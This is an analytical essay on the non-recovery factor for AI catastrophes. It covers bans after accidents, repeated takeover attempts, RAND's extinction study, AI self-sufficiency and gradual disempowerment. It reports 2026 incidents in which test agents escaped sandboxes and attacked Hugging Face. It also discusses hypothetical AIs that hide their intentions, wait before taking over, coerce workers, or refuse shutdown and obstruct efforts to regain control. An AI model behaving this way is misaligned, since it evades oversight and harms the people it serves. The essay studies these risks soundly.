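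After a high-impact incident, he expects the response to extend beyond the system that failed. Companies might recall products, governments might pass laws and countries might sign agreements. A frightening enough failure could even lead to previously unthinkable worldwide bans on some automated systems. He points out that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power, although he thinks this may have done more harm than good.

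He still considers it too optimistic to rely on warning shots, for three reasons. First, people may recognise a problem without being able to solve it. If they penalise an AI for lying, for example, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. Second, warning shots may become rarer as AI systems grow more capable, even if the systems are no safer, and people could wrongly conclude that they had fixed the earlier problems. Third, some developers may carry on regardless, because they think the risk is small or want the profit and power, and this puts pressure on more cautious competitors to do the same.

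Carlsmith compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s, but the problem is still getting worse. He acknowledges that harm from AI could be more immediate and easier to trace to its cause, which might make people respond faster. But AI could also improve faster than people respond. A warning that comes a few months before a much stronger system may leave time for a company to recall a product, which can take days, but not for a treaty, which may take years.

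### When accidents lead to a ban

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne examine the strongest form of correction, a ban, in *AI Survival Stories*. They describe four ways humanity could survive AI for the next few thousand years:

- Scientific barriers prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
- People ban the research that would lead to it.
- Extremely powerful AI systems exist, but destroying humanity wouldn't serve their goals.
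- People can reliably detect and disable any systems that would try to destroy humanity.

They count both near-extinction and a world in which people can no longer make meaningful choices as failures to survive. They don't count political control by AI systems on its own as a failure, so some outcomes they call survival could still be existential catastrophes on Ord's definition.

In their view, a ban faces three obstacles. People disagree about whether AI threatens humanity's existence, developers have a lot to gain from building it, and anyone who stops may fall behind a rival. A serious accident could help with the first and third by convincing people of the danger and giving rival countries an obvious thing to agree on, such as banning the capability that caused the accident.

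A larger accident is more likely to lead to a ban but less likely to happen. Here are some invented figures:

| Accident | Chance that it happens | Chance that it leads to a ban | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90% | 2% | 1.8% |
| Medium | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| Enormous | 1% | 95% | about 1% |

With these figures, the medium accident offers the best chance of a ban. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that an AI must clearly have caused the accident and there must be no easy fix, because people tend to blame human error or a single correctable fault. A near miss might also be enough.

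They raise two objections to this survival story themselves. First, many deadly technologies have never been banned. Cars, for example, kill over a million people a year. Second, although the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, no ban or taboo that followed an accident has yet influenced technology for a thousand years. A ban on powerful AI that lasted fifty years might only postpone the next takeover attempt.

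They also describe a case in which good safety technology indirectly leads to a worse outcome. A safety measure stops an AI system that would have destroyed a small city. Because the city survives, nobody bans further development, and a later system gets past the same safety measure and destroys humanity. They suggest that safety researchers should be ready to use any accident or near miss to argue for a ban. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since preventing one saves lives and may hardly affect the chance of a ban.

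Someone who favours this story could still expect a high risk. One of the paper's illustrative sets of estimates gives a 5% chance that scientific barriers save humanity, 30% for a ban, 20% for the AI systems' goals and 10% for detection, each assuming that the earlier ones have failed. The chance that all four fail is 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.90, or about 48%. With no chance of a ban, it would be about 68%.

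### Surviving more than one attempt

If humanity survives a takeover attempt and rebuilds everything the AI damaged, developers can still build another AI that tries again. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that even small risks add up over thousands of years. They also suspect that developers will respond to effective safety measures by building more powerful systems, which would bring back the danger.

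Five independent takeover attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, have a 41% chance of producing at least one takeover, as with the five incidents in the discussion of Carlsmith's estimate. The table compares this with a case in which people learn from each failure and a case in which each AI is more capable than the last.

| How the chance of success changes | Chance for each of the five attempts | At least one succeeds |
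|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 10% each time | 41% |
| It halves after each failure | 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, 0.6% | 18% |
| It rises by 10 points with each attempt | 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% | 85% |

If people kept halving the chance, the total would stay below 19% however many attempts followed. If the chance stayed at 10%, the total would reach 88% after 20 attempts. Growing AI capability could also cancel out what people learn. If people's defences halve the chance each time but the next AI's abilities double it, the total after five attempts is again 41%.

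The attempts may not be independent, because people might use much the same defences against all of them. Suppose the defences are equally likely to stop every attempt or to fail against 20% of them. The average chance of success is still 10%, but the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds drops to 34%. Each failed attempt would also be some evidence that the defences were good, as long as later systems were no more capable than earlier ones.

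The number of attempts alone is also a poor measure of the total risk. A capable AI that waited until it had a 50% chance of success and then tried once would be more dangerous than all five attempts at 10% combined.

All these figures give the chance of a takeover. If 83% of takeovers are permanent, five attempts that each have a 10% chance of success carry a 35% chance of a permanent loss. This assumes that people recover from the failed attempts, which would be much less certain if one of them killed most of the population.

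### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The research institute METR found that about 700 agents took part in the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*. OpenAI deactivated the research prototype involved, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it (OpenAI, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the company also paused some of its AI training for two weeks and kept its largest planned runs on hold for longer.

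OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and it led to several of the responses Carlsmith had predicted. OpenAI began rewriting its main safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that banks are limiting what their own agents can access and how long they can run. In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack and other alleged incidents.

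But OpenAI was slow to notice the attack. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026), Hugging Face's reconstruction covers activity from 9 to 13 July, and OpenAI detected nothing unusual until 19 July. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the attack first appeared in May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier signs.

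In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of its models accessing other organisations' systems without permission (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*). On 20 September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during training, although the company had already tightened its security. California alleges in its complaint, which no court has yet tested, that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*).

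OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models again. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape its test environments, and fixed the weaknesses they found. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed the ones affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

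These events show that people can still contain today's systems and that a leading company will accept some delay to do so. OpenAI says the stricter security brought "great cost and delays" to its research. But another escape followed the first round of fixes, which supports Carlsmith's point that recognising a problem doesn't solve it. The incidents meet only some of the conditions for an accident that leads to a ban. AI agents clearly caused them, but the damage was limited and OpenAI treated the weaknesses as fixable.

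They are much weaker evidence about a deliberate bid for power by a more capable AI. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for answers to the test, and OpenAI found no malicious intent, according to Fortune (2026). An agent that wants test answers has little reason to resist shutdown once it has them, or to behave well for years while it waits for a better opportunity, whereas an AI that wanted lasting power would have reason to do both.

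Counting incidents doesn't solve this problem. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times. If those had been 80 independent takeover attempts with the same chance of success, 80 failures would suggest that the chance was below about 4%, because a higher chance would probably have produced at least one success. But the July agents were trying to get test answers, and stronger systems may behave very differently, so the 4% figure can't be used to estimate the chance that future attempts would succeed.

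Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a September essay quoted by IBTimes UK that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, and warned of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast resembles Carlsmith's example of an AI that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers, so shutting down one research model would no longer be enough.

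### What emergency plans assume about containment

Emergency planners also treat early detection as essential. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn that containment may not work if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone notices. They consider ordinary cybersecurity necessary but possibly insufficient. They also found that AI companies' safety frameworks set no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response.

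They recommend that companies prepare quick, flexible containment measures, agree in advance on when to escalate an incident, and practise their response. Such plans could make each takeover attempt more likely to fail, but they depend on people detecting it in time. Developers do most of the monitoring themselves, with little independent checking, and an AI may behave differently in tests than in use.

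*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, proposes a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, worrying behaviour appears only in research or controlled tests. At level 4, incidents are widespread in systems already in use, with measurable harm or evidence that an AI is strategically hiding what it does. At level 5, an AI has fundamentally compromised people's means of control, corrective measures don't work, and few options for containment remain.

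The July attack is hard to place on this scale because it began in a controlled test but reached another company's working systems. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to develop gradually, which would give people time to act at the lower levels. But an AI that hid its intentions until it was ready could skip most of those levels. The definition of Level 5 doesn't specify whether the loss of control is permanent, and the scale has no further level for people regaining control.

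## Collapse with no AI left running

The triggering event here is a collapse of civilisation that AI caused or made worse, after which no AI system still runs. An AI might spread a pathogen, set off a war or bring down the power grids, then stop working because the people who kept it running had died or left their jobs. The survivors would have lost nearly everything, but no AI would be there to stop them rebuilding, so the argument from a surviving AI wouldn't apply.

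Such a collapse could happen without an AI intending it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad paths to catastrophe that experts worry about: people using powerful AI as a weapon, and people losing control of it. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, also lists wars that start because automated systems miscalculate.

Copies of the AI might remain on storage drives. But to run them, the survivors would first need working computers and a steady power supply, and by the time they had those, they would have done much of the rebuilding.

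### What an AI needs to outlast people

An essay on the AI Impacts blog argues that an AI that killed everyone today would probably doom itself. People operate the power plants and replace the parts that break. GPUs, the chips that run most large AI systems, last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires a global supply chain with only a few key companies at each step. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in engineers' heads.

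In *Self-sufficient AI*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) defines the point at which this dependence would end. A self-sufficient AI population is a set of AI systems, with their chips, power supply and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Its robots would have to repair the grid, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch those into chips. If people still did most of the physical work at power plants when they died, even a very capable AI might not be able to build enough robots before the power failed.

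Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. In a 2026 debate with Cotra, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about robots. Cotra thinks humanoid robots aren't very useful yet mainly because the AI controlling them isn't good enough, which could change quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are a problem too. Robot hands are much less capable than human ones, and a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor can't replace a worker whose body lasts for decades. He also points to sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed about to spread everywhere six years ago and still haven't.

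Lee's other objection concerns unwritten knowledge. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI systems on much of this knowledge, because automating chip production is profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. She also thinks AI might skip humanoid robots by inventing tiny self-replicating machines. Lee's examples have at least happened, but they come from ordinary businesses with thin margins and may be a poor guide to an industry under heavy pressure to expand.

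The difference matters for recovery. If a disaster in 2045 killed everyone who maintains AI, Cotra would expect the AI systems to keep running and Lee would expect them to stop.

An AI could also survive with some human help. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. A disaster that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave about 800,000, far too few. If half of humanity died, 4 billion would remain, and the AI's survival would depend on whether the people it needed were alive and still working. If automation cut the number needed to a few thousand, an AI might get by with a small group that it had persuaded or threatened. It might also last a few years on spare chips and its own solar panels, which could be long enough to do the survivors much more harm.

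### Why a patient AI would wait

An AI with long-term goals would have good reason not to kill the people it depended on. Cotra says AI systems would need to become self-sufficient before wiping out the last humans, or they would stop running. The essay on the AI Impacts blog adds that an AI could be sure it could replace people only by testing this, and that people would notice an AI running chip factories much more easily than they would notice it deceiving them about its goals.

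But the AI could take power first and test those skills afterwards. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (Existential Risk Observatory, 2025) notes that conquerors rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the country's population of 9 million. An AI that gained control this way could keep people working while it built their replacements. In the discussion below the article, a defender of its argument says the AI would have billions of years to carry out its plans.

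If an AI is capable and patient, its dependence on people mostly delays the killing until after the takeover, so it would be a mistake to treat that dependence as protection. A collapse with no AI left running is more likely to come from an AI that misjudged what it needed, an AI with no long-term goals, or people who used AI to attack one another.

### RAND's study of extinction

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He and two colleagues hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this by examining nuclear war, pathogens and climate change as possible routes. They counted only the death of every human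 as extinction, not a collapse with survivors.

They concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 nuclear warheads in the world. People are too spread out for the explosions to reach everyone, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. The resulting fires would also produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

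The RAND researchers were more worried about pathogens, and thought a combination of them could probably be close to 100% lethal. But some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach and kill them afterwards. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's conclusion that by then the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down". The researchers couldn't rule out extinction by this route or say whether it was likely.

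The researchers considered only the third route, deliberately overheating the planet, a true extinction threat. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of these gases could leave nowhere on Earth for people to live. An AI would have to organise and hide their production, and the researchers found it unclear what AI would contribute to such a plan.

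Vermeer writes that an AI would need four things to cause extinction: the goal of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without people. The last requirement fits the pathogen route well, because an AI that stopped halfway through would leave the isolated communities alive. It fits the heating route less well, because once enough gas was in the atmosphere, the planet would keep warming whether or not the AI was still running. According to The Sociable, the study's minimum capabilities for that route don't include surviving without people. So recovery is more likely if no AI survives, but it isn't guaranteed.

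The Existential Risk Observatory objects that a superintelligent AI needn't limit itself to three methods people have already thought of. This is a fair objection to concluding that AI can't cause extinction, though it gives no reason to think a fourth method exists. RAND tested only for extinction, which is a bigger limitation when judging the chance of recovery. RAND warns that a collapsed society might have enough survivors to continue the species and still face a high risk of extinction, because it would be much more vulnerable to the next catastrophe.

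### Whether the survivors would die out

In 2020 the researcher Luisa Rodriguez looked at what would happen to survivors in roughly the first generation after a collapse. She considered three disasters of increasing severity.

| Deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Chance that extinction follows directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | "Exceedingly unlikely" |
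| 90% | 800 million | Major infrastructure damage and severe climate change | "Very unlikely" |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive infrastructure damage and temporary climate change | "Fairly unlikely" |

Part of her reasoning is that survivors would have time to learn. Food, fuel, tools and medicine would remain in shops and warehouses, and would last longer if fewer people survived. If 99.99% of people died, the supplies would spoil before the survivors could use them up. Between 1 and 2 billion people already live by subsistence farming, and many survivors would know how to grow food.

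Rodriguez also estimates that a population needs at least 100 to 1,000 people to avoid serious inbreeding. If 800,000 survivors lived in 800 separate groups of 1,000, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of losing them all would be 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. The result depends heavily on group size. With 80 groups of 10,000 and the same 99%, the chance of losing them all would be 45%. But Rodriguez thinks 90% is the most anyone should assume for groups that large, and at 90% the chance falls to about 1 in 5,000. She guesses that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

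These calculations assume that the groups' fates are independent. If a single cause, such as a virus that persisted in animals, had a 5% chance of killing every group, the chance of extinction would be at least 5% however many groups there were. Rodriguez acknowledges that her figures are too low if the groups' fates are linked, but she argues that disasters nearly always hit some regions harder than others. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review, likewise says a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone across all the environments people live in.

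That argument applies well to a nuclear war that AI started by accident, since the smoke and fallout would be the same as in any other nuclear war. It applies less well to a pathogen that someone designed and released with AI's help so that it would reach everyone, because such an attacker would try to remove the regional differences that Rodriguez relies on.

Her estimates are also rough. She spent only an hour or two on several of the questions and calls the work a first step. A commenter on her post thought foraging might support fewer people than it did in the past, because desperate survivors could hunt edible animals to extinction before their own numbers fell.

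### Whether they would rebuild

To recover, the survivors would also have to rebuild before another disaster, such as an asteroid impact, wiped them out. Rodriguez thinks they would have plenty of time. In the interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), she guessed that returning to today's technology would take a couple of thousand years at the longest. Humans have survived for at least 100,000 years, most of it as hunter-gatherers, which suggests that natural disasters rarely threaten the whole species. If the natural risk of extinction were 1 in 100,000 per year, the risk over two thousand years would be about 2%. RAND warns that a small population might face a higher risk.

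The population could recover sooner than technology. At 2.2% a year, the fastest growth on record, a population increases tenfold in a little over a century. Growing from 800,000 back to 8 billion takes four tenfold increases, or about 420 years. At the slower rate Rodriguez gives for early farming societies, each tenfold increase takes 240 years and the whole recovery takes about 960.

Skills could be harder to get back. No single person knows how to run a power grid, so the survivors would have to piece that knowledge together from manuals and the remaining workers. Rodriguez expects the most useful knowledge, such as the fact that germs cause disease, to survive because so many people know it. But small groups can lose skills over generations, when too few people learn them for anyone to match the best teachers. She mentions Polynesian islanders who lost the ability to build boats.

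*W-Risk and the Technological Wavefront*, a 2018 post about Nell Watson's ideas, is more pessimistic. Much of what people know exists only in their memories or on media that survivors couldn't read, so some technology might be lost permanently. Watson recommends storing documentation for several generations of technology and finding ways to rebuild an energy supply without much fossil fuel. People have already burned much of the easily reached coal that powered the first industrial revolution.

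Survivors would have some advantages over their ancestors, including scrap metal, machines to take apart and the knowledge that industry is possible. During the war in Bosnia, people put car engines into rivers to generate electricity, but running a steelworks is much harder. In a later study, *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, Rodriguez (2022) concluded that people could industrialise again, but that it might take much longer than the first time because of scarcer resources and lost knowledge. The study is now labelled "outdated research", so it is weak support for either side.

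Some places might never collapse. Ord argues in *The Precipice* that New Zealand is an unlikely target in a nuclear war and would escape the worst of a nuclear winter because the sea moderates its climate. He finds it "hard to see" why it wouldn't keep most of its technology and institutions. Michael Aird, in *Why I’m less optimistic than Toby Ord about New Zealand*, agrees that New Zealand would probably avoid attack and severe crop losses, but thinks it could collapse anyway because global trade would stop, foreign governments might use force to get food, and perhaps more than a billion people might try to get in.

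Aird puts the chance of economic and technological recovery from a collapse at "probably >50%". He is less sure that values and institutions would recover, because nobody knows whether democracy or the abolition of slavery was bound to happen. A rebuilt civilisation might have electricity and computers and still keep slaves. Aird quotes Nick Beckstead, who also considered full recovery significantly more likely than not, but thought we couldn't be confident that humanity would still reach its full potential after surviving a collapse.

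If Aird is right, the non-recovery factor for such a collapse is probably below 0.5, unless societies often recover their technology but remain stuck with terrible institutions. Rodriguez's work suggests a much lower figure for disasters that leave hundreds of millions alive. Both are well below the 0.83 calculated earlier for a completed takeover.

### Which hazard the disaster counts under

Forecasters may not count these disasters as AI catastrophes. RAND's risk assessment for the US government (2024) treats AI, nuclear war and severe pandemics as three separate hazards, and counts pandemics that result from synthetic biology as severe pandemics. If a terrorist group used AI to design a virus that killed a billion people, one forecaster could reasonably put those deaths under pandemics and another under AI.

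The choice changes the non-recovery factor for AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 possible futures contain a completed AI takeover, and that 8 of those takeovers are permanent. Another 10 futures contain a pandemic or war that AI helped cause and that leaves no AI running, and humanity fails to recover in 2 of them.

| What counts as an AI disaster | AI disasters | Permanent | Non-recovery factor |
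|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers, and pandemics or wars that AI helped to cause | 20 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Takeovers only | 10 | 8 | 0.8 |

The futures and humanity's total risk are the same in both rows. The second forecaster has only moved the disasters that people usually recover from into other categories.

Something similar may affect the published forecasts. The Metaculus series asks which hazard would cause a global catastrophe, and its users think near-extinction is much more likely after an AI catastrophe than after a biological one. Users who counted AI-designed pandemics as biological would have been thinking mostly of takeovers and other attacks by AI systems when they answered the AI question. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey asked about deaths that AI would "directly" cause, and that wording could also exclude a war that began with an AI's false alarm. Adding up separate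 forecasts for AI, pandemics and nuclear war could instead count the same AI-designed virus twice, if two forecasters each included it.

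## Disempowerment that humans could reverse

The triggering event could also be disempowerment without any collapse. Billions of people are alive and hospitals and factories run, but AI systems make the decisions that matter and people can't currently overrule them. The non-recovery factor is the chance that people never regain the ability to overrule them.

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, permanent disempowerment requires people to lose meaningful influence and permanently lack any realistic means of regaining it. Relying on AI doesn't meet these conditions by itself. If a country lets AI run its power grid but its parliament can still replace the system or change what it does, its people haven't lost control.

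### Three forms of disempowerment

Bales distinguishes three forms of disempowerment, and people would need different things to recover from each.

In domination, AI systems have illegitimate power to make people do what they otherwise wouldn't. A basketball coach's power over players isn't domination, because the players consent to it and benefit from it. An AI might seek to dominate people to use their labour or to stop them from threatening it. To end domination, people would have to ensure that the AI systems lose more than they gain by using force, perhaps by refusing to work or by allying with a rival AI. This is possible only while AI systems are in what Bales calls the Goldilocks zone, where they can overpower people but still need their labour or are threatened by their resistance.

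Bales suggests in a footnote that disempowerment might be temporary for this reason. An AI that outgrew the zone might leave people alone, particularly if its goals were limited in time and scale. But it would also have one less reason to avoid harming them.

Incapacitation means that people can no longer build good lives, for example because they can't get food and shelter or form relationships. To reverse it, they would need enough land, energy and other resources. An AI might leave them plenty if its goals were modest, but nothing if its goals always required more resources.

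The third form, disenfranchisement, is the loss of human influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. To reverse it, people would need real authority over laws, armies and research, and enough knowledge to use it. Wealth alone wouldn't be enough. Disenfranchisement matters most for the non-recovery factor, because people could live comfortably for thousands of years in a civilisation whose direction no human could change.

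### How people could lose power gradually

Bales writes about AI systems that seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could end up powerless even if no AI tries to take over.

The argument starts from the premise that states and firms serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people. If a government mistreats everyone, its workers may strike, its tax revenue may fall and its soldiers may refuse orders.

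AI could weaken both kinds of influence. Where AI is cheaper or better than workers, firms replace them, and competitors that keep their workers fall behind. As more income comes from AI-run firms, the state depends less on taxing wages. It also needs fewer clerks and soldiers. People can still vote and protest, but the government loses less by ignoring them. States and firms can then increasingly pursue goals they already reward, such as profit or military strength, even where these harm people. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI systems may pursue such goals more aggressively than human employees would.

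Disempowerment can be relative, where people might keep getting richer while their share of wealth and influence shrinks, or absolute, where they might be unable to meet even their basic needs.

The loss of human influence becomes hard to reverse because it affects the economy, culture and the state together. People normally use their influence in one of these to correct another, as when voters make a government regulate an industry. If AI-run firms shape the laws and AI-made media shape what voters want, people can no longer make such corrections, and they may have lost the influence they need by the time they try to regain control. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss could become "effectively irreversible". This could happen without any AI planning it or seeking power.

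*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, from AI that displaces workers to people who can't afford to survive. It recommends managing how AI becomes part of society and ensuring that people's needs are met. This would help prevent incapacitation but not necessarily disenfranchisement, because people who live on state payments instead of wages can't strike, however generous the payments are.

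Forecasts that count only deaths or damage would exclude a gradual loss of this kind, just as they exclude a takeover without deaths. AI Impacts' survey question would include it if the disempowerment was severe and permanent.

### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes disempowerment worse but leave out feedback that would slow it. He expects strikes, sabotage and political movements against AI, and points out that many of the workers it threatens are highly skilled and may be good at organising. The European Union also protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls China's economy. He therefore expects AI's effects to differ between countries and sometimes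 to reverse.

This is a good objection to the idea that the whole world will drift the same way. A country that kept human officials would preserve the skills needed to govern without AI, and other countries could learn from it. But resistance doesn't always succeed. Jedlička's examples include the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and he acknowledges that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. He also thinks that people whose income depends on AI could become a powerful group defending it, so those who wanted to reverse course might have to defeat other humans first.

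Kulveit and colleagues had already partly answered Jedlička's objection by assuming, as he notes, that security forces equipped with AI would hold off a revolution. He considers their treatment of conflict too brief, but the assumption does reflect a real difference from past revolts, in which soldiers could change sides. His objection is strongest for the early stages, when employers still need workers and governments still need soldiers, and applies less to what people could do afterward.

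### What people would need to regain control

To reverse their disempowerment, people have to notice it, agree to act, have a legal or physical way to switch off the AI systems, and be able to cope without them. If each condition had an 80% chance of being met, given the ones before it, the chance of success would be about 41%.

People may not notice that they have been disempowered, because nothing has visibly gone wrong. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines conversations between people and AI assistants, points out that someone can be disempowered in a particular situation without losing any ability, for example when an AI substitutes its own values for the user's. A voter who lets an assistant choose a candidate could still choose one unaided, so the loss is easy to reverse, but only if the voter sees a reason to.

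It is harder to predict whether people could coordinate, because they would probably have AI advisers too. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes a discussion of whether collective problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. Suppose that several neighbouring territories are in an arms race and each has an AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or they might race to commit themselves first. The territories with weaker diplomats might also reject a complicated power-sharing agreement for fear that it would eventually disempower them.

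People may also disagree about whether there is anything to reverse. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, one group can be in control while another has lost it. For example, a president who is happy with what the AI does might see no problem, even if nobody else in the country has any say.

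Under their definition, people can also lose control without an AI gaining it. Thousands of separate AI systems could make an economy too complicated for anyone to steer, without any one of them being in charge. Switching the systems off would remove the source of the disruption, but people would still need the skills to run the economy themselves. Chin and colleagues give the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but stays hungry because he can't cook.

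### A state that runs on AI

Suppose a country with 100,000 civil servants gradually hands its administration to AI. Each year a tenth of the remaining staff leave, and the state doesn't replace them. Collecting taxes and paying pensions without AI would take 50,000 trained people. These numbers are invented.

| Year | Trained staff left | What the AI does | If people try to switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
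| 2 | 81,000 | Drafts letters and sorts claims for officials to decide | Waiting times grow |
| 7 | 48,000 | Decides most claims, with appeals to officials | Some payments arrive months late |
| 15 | 21,000 | Sets budgets and writes laws that ministers approve | Many pensions and hospital supplies stop |
| 25 | 7,000 | Chooses its successors and directs the police | It may refuse, and if it doesn't, most services stop |

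In the seventh year, the country loses the ability to run its basic services by hand. People might not notice, because the only change that year is that about 5,000 more people leave. In year 15, parliament can still legally end the arrangement, but doing so would leave pensioners without money. A politician who proposed it would probably lose the next election.

The AI doesn't have to resist for this to happen. Jedlička explains that people often get stuck with a technology, even when a better one is available, because of sunk costs, established routines and the need to coordinate with others. The United States had more than twenty incompatible railway gauges before the Civil War. Once a country settles on a standard gauge, it can still choose another, but it would have to rebuild its tracks and trains.

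A gradual handover would be much less disruptive than a sudden stop. Even in year 15, the state could train 30,000 people over several years while the AI kept paying pensions, then take back one office at a time. This should work if the AI follows ministers' instructions. But an AI that wanted to keep its position would have years to notice the plan and obstruct it. The same dependence on AI is therefore far more likely to be permanent if the AI is a misaligned agent than if it follows instructions.

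The state could also have kept 50,000 trained staff from the start and had them run the offices without AI for a week each year. This precaution would be expensive, and a government under pressure to cut costs might drop it after a few uneventful years. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures with a similar purpose, including tracking how much influence people have lost, limiting AI's influence and strengthening that of humans. These measures are easiest to introduce while people still have plenty of influence, but they may also seem least necessary then.

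### Sharing power and technological resets

If people couldn't remove a misaligned AI, or weren't willing to accept the consequences of removing it, they might try to share power with it. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI with weapons so powerful that continued conflict would be extremely destructive. The two sides might reach a compromise, or people might confine the AI to some limited area of activity. He doubts that either arrangement would be stable, just as he doubts that leaving an AI's backup copies running would be.

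Bales gives some reasons why such an arrangement might last. War is risky even for the stronger side, and trade can get it what it wants with fewer resources. People could use the AI systems they still controlled to help defend themselves, and if several AI systems were competing for power, people could ally with some against others. Weapons that could survive a first attack and strike back might also make it too dangerous for an AI to seize the Earth's resources.

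These reasons hold only while people have something to offer the AI or threaten it with. If its industry and defences grew much faster than theirs, people might no longer be able to make it keep a deal struck when the two sides were nearly equal. A power-sharing agreement is therefore stronger evidence that people will recover if it lets them rebuild their strength than if it only stops the fighting.

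The alternative is a technological reset. Carlsmith mentions two, shutting down the internet and destroying every computer, and the second would be far more damaging. People could restore a network they had shut down, but if they destroyed every computer, they would have to rebuild much of the industry that makes them. In the example of the state, either measure would do far more harm in year 25 than in year 2.

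A reset would also be hard to carry out. It would have to cover nearly the whole world, since an AI could survive in any country that kept its data centres running. Governments would need to agree on it, perhaps over networks that the AI could monitor. The longer an AI went unnoticed, the harder a reset would be. Even after a reset, people would still know how to build another AI.

Whether a reset is worth the harm it causes depends on how likely people are to recover without one. Suppose a reset has a 2% chance of causing a collapse from which humanity never recovers. If it doesn't cause one, it is equally likely to restore human control or leave the chance of recovery unchanged. If people had a 90% chance of never recovering without the reset, it would lower that chance to 46%. But if that chance was only 5%, the reset would lower it to about 4.5%, while doing enormous harm to people alive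 at the time. The people deciding wouldn't know which situation they were in.

### When reversal is possible but unlikely

In many of these cases, nobody can identify a moment when recovery becomes impossible. Parliament can still legally end the contract, and the AI could decide to hand back power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* asks whether people have "realistic means" of restoring their influence, which leaves open how unlikely a means can be before it stops being realistic.

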